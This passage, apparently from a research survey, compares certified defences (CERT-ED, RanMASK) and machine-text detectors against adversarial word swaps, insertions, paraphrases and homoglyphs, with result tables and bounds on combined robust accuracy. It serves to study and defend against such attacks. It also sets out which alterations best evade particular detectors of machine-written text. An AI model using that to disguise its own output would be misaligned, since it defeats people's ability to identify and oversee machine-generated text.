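Each radius contains a huge number of texts, most of them nonsense. For the satirical news, the median guarantee covers at least 10⁵⁴ versions of an article. At the same accuracy, the guarantee can cover up to 10¹⁰ times as many versions as RanMASK's. RanMASK is a smoothing method that hides words instead of deleting them and certifies only replacements.

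### Why a paraphrase exceeds the radius

A typical CERT-ED guarantee for a film review covers up to two edits, and rewriting a single sentence can take more. Putting the 12-word review of the young cast into the passive took six edits, and moving its praise to the front took ten. The one rewritten sentence that made an LSTM classify the enthusiastic review of a dog groomer as negative also takes six.

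The longer news articles have a higher median radius, but they also have more sentences to rewrite. Eight edits are about 2% of a 385-word article. The guarantee doesn't apply to a paraphrase outside the certified radius, though the classifier may still classify it correctly, since most texts beyond the limit could be harmless.

A larger radius would not always be an improvement. Even a guarantee for one edit requires the classifier to give the same label after "not" is added, which can reverse the verdict of a short review. Huang and colleagues recognise that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, and they suspect that smoothing hurts performance most on IMDB because sentiment can depend on a single word.

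Zhang and colleagues leave out sentence-level attacks because these have difficulty preserving meaning, and Bouri and Saoud give a similar reason. Preserving meaning is as much a problem for word swaps such as BAE's, which often left readers unsure of the sentiment, as it is for paraphrase. It therefore doesn't justify certifying robustness to word swaps while ignoring sentence-level attacks.

### Protection beyond the certificate

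A defence may help against attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues tested this directly by attacking RanMASK with CLARE and with the version of BAE that only inserts words. The table gives after-attack accuracy on 1,000 texts per dataset. Both defences hid or deleted 90% of the words.

| Attack | AG News, RoBERTa | AG News, RanMASK | AG News, CERT-ED | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, RanMASK | IMDB, CERT-ED |
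|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 22.1% | 48.5% | 56.1% | 8.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 29.0% | 45.1% | 54.4% | 9.2% | 52.4% | 55.3% |
| DeepWordBug | 43.5% | 47.7% | 56.9% | 30.0% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| BAE, insertion only | 58.5% | 79.6% | 78.1% | 28.1% | 81.9% | 71.1% |
| CLARE | 29.5% | 77.3% | 67.9% | 50.3% | 85.5% | 82.3% |

RanMASK raised accuracy under CLARE on AG News from 29.5% to 77.3%, although it has no guarantee against a single inserted word. It also did better than CERT-ED, which has such a guarantee. Some of RanMASK's protection plausibly extends to insertions because a mask hides an inserted word as readily as a replaced one.

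The size of the effect is much less certain. Huang and colleagues gave each attack ten minutes per text, counted a timeout as a failed attack, and limited CLARE to 10,000 queries. RanMASK takes about three times as long as CERT-ED to respond to a query, so an attack has less opportunity to find an error. On AG News, CLARE made an average of 4,253 queries to RanMASK and 8,891 to CERT-ED. On IMDB, most of the CLARE and BAE attacks on RanMASK ran out of time. On the satirical news, every CLARE attack on both defences ran out of time, so neither defence lost any accuracy.

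In a second test, which avoids the time limit, Huang and colleagues tested the defended models on examples that had already fooled the ordinary RoBERTa model. For CLARE's examples on AG News, RanMASK correctly classified 93.51% of the original texts and 90.41% of the altered ones. For TextFooler's examples, the figures were 94.08% and 90.77%, so insertions and merges lowered accuracy no more than word swaps did. But these examples were made to fool the ordinary model, and A2T also handled such examples well before a new attack defeated it.

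Both tests therefore favour the defence. They make it likely that random masking gives some protection against insertions, but can't show how much would remain against an attacker with more time. Neither test includes a paraphrase attack.

### Synonyms and paraphrases in the 2025 shared task

In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare defences against both kinds of change. They ran a competition for detectors, which are classifiers that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Their dataset, RAID, contains machine-written texts with 11 kinds of alteration, including synonym swaps, paraphrases, misspellings, inserted paragraphs and homoglyphs (look-alike characters). The teams had the code for every alteration and could train their detectors on the altered texts.

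Detecting machine-written text has one advantage over sentiment classification, which is that a machine-written text is still machine-written after a program paraphrases it. The correct label therefore doesn't depend on whether the paraphrase preserves every detail of the meaning.

The scores are true positive rates, the share of machine-written texts that a detector caught, at a 5% false positive rate. For each detector and type of text, the organisers set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written texts. The table gives the average over 26 detectors, including four baselines, and the scores of five of them.

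| Detector | Homoglyphs | Paraphrase | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all detectors | 49.2% | 60.6% | 61.3% |
| Leidos v1.0.2 | 97.3% | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| Pangram | 91.9% | 91.6% | 96.2% |
| ALERT v1.1 | 68.5% | 57.7% | 87.3% |
| Binoculars (baseline) | 37.7% | 80.3% | 43.5% |
| MOSAIC-5 | 90.2% | 70.3% | 22.7% |

These were the three hardest alterations on average. Synonyms were almost as hard as paraphrase, even for teams that knew exactly how the swaps would be made, which is evidence that substitution is not a solved problem. By comparison, the average was 66.8% for misspellings and 67.4% for inserted paragraphs.

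The two averages are nearly equal, but some detectors did much better on one attack than on the other. ALERT, which compares writing styles, did almost 30 points better on synonyms than on paraphrases. Binoculars and MOSAIC-5, which judge a text by how predictable it is to language models, did far better on paraphrases. Synonym swaps probably make machine-written text less predictable, whereas a model's paraphrase still reads like the output of a model. Testing Binoculars only on paraphrases, or ALERT only on synonyms, would therefore greatly overestimate the detector's robustness.

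The top five detectors caught 96% to 99% of the texts with synonym swaps and 92% to 96% of the paraphrases. But RAID's alterations are fixed in advance, not adapted to the detector, so they are weaker than a search such as TextFooler's. The texts also contain accidental clues. For example, all the machine-written recipes but none of the human ones had numbered steps. When Dugan and colleagues removed the most obvious clues, the score of a detector they had trained fell from 92.67 to 89.67. The generators range from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Dugan and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to models or domains that the detectors have not seen.

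### One score for several attack families

AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark, combines word-level, sentence-level and human-written attacks for several language tasks. An attacker needs only one attack to work, so a classifier tested against several should be judged by its combined robust accuracy, the share of texts it gets right under every attack.

This figure can't be calculated from each attack's success rate alone. Suppose a classifier gets 100 texts right, and a word-swap attack, an insertion attack and a paraphrase attack each make it misclassify 30 of them.

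| Overlap between the attacks | Texts broken by at least one | Texts that survive all three |
|---|---|---|
| All three break the same 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Each breaks texts independently of the others | about 66 | about 34 |
| Each breaks a different 30 | 90 | 10 |

The average accuracy under attack is 70% in every row. If A is the accuracy without an attack and bᵢ the share of all texts that attack i breaks, the combined figure R must satisfy

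max(0, A − Σ bᵢ) ≤ R ≤ A − max bᵢ

These limits can be informative when few attacks on a classifier succeed. On the unreliable news data, CERT-ED's accuracy was 99.3% before an attack and between 92.4% and 96.6% after each of the five attacks. If all five were run on the same sample, its combined accuracy must be between 74.3% and 92.4%. On AG News, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 54.4%, which is too wide to be very useful.

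The leading detector in the shared task, Leidos v1.0.2, caught 97.7% of the machine-written texts on average. If an attacker could choose the most effective of the 11 alterations for each text, the detector would catch at most 92.3% and perhaps as few as 73.7%.

Researchers could replace these ranges with exact figures by publishing which texts each attack broke. Even then, the figures would be an upper limit on the share of texts that survive an attacker who can mix attack families within one text. If replacing "film" and adding "French" each leave a classifier's answer unchanged, making both changes might still alter it, but the text would be counted as a survivor when the attacks are tested separately.
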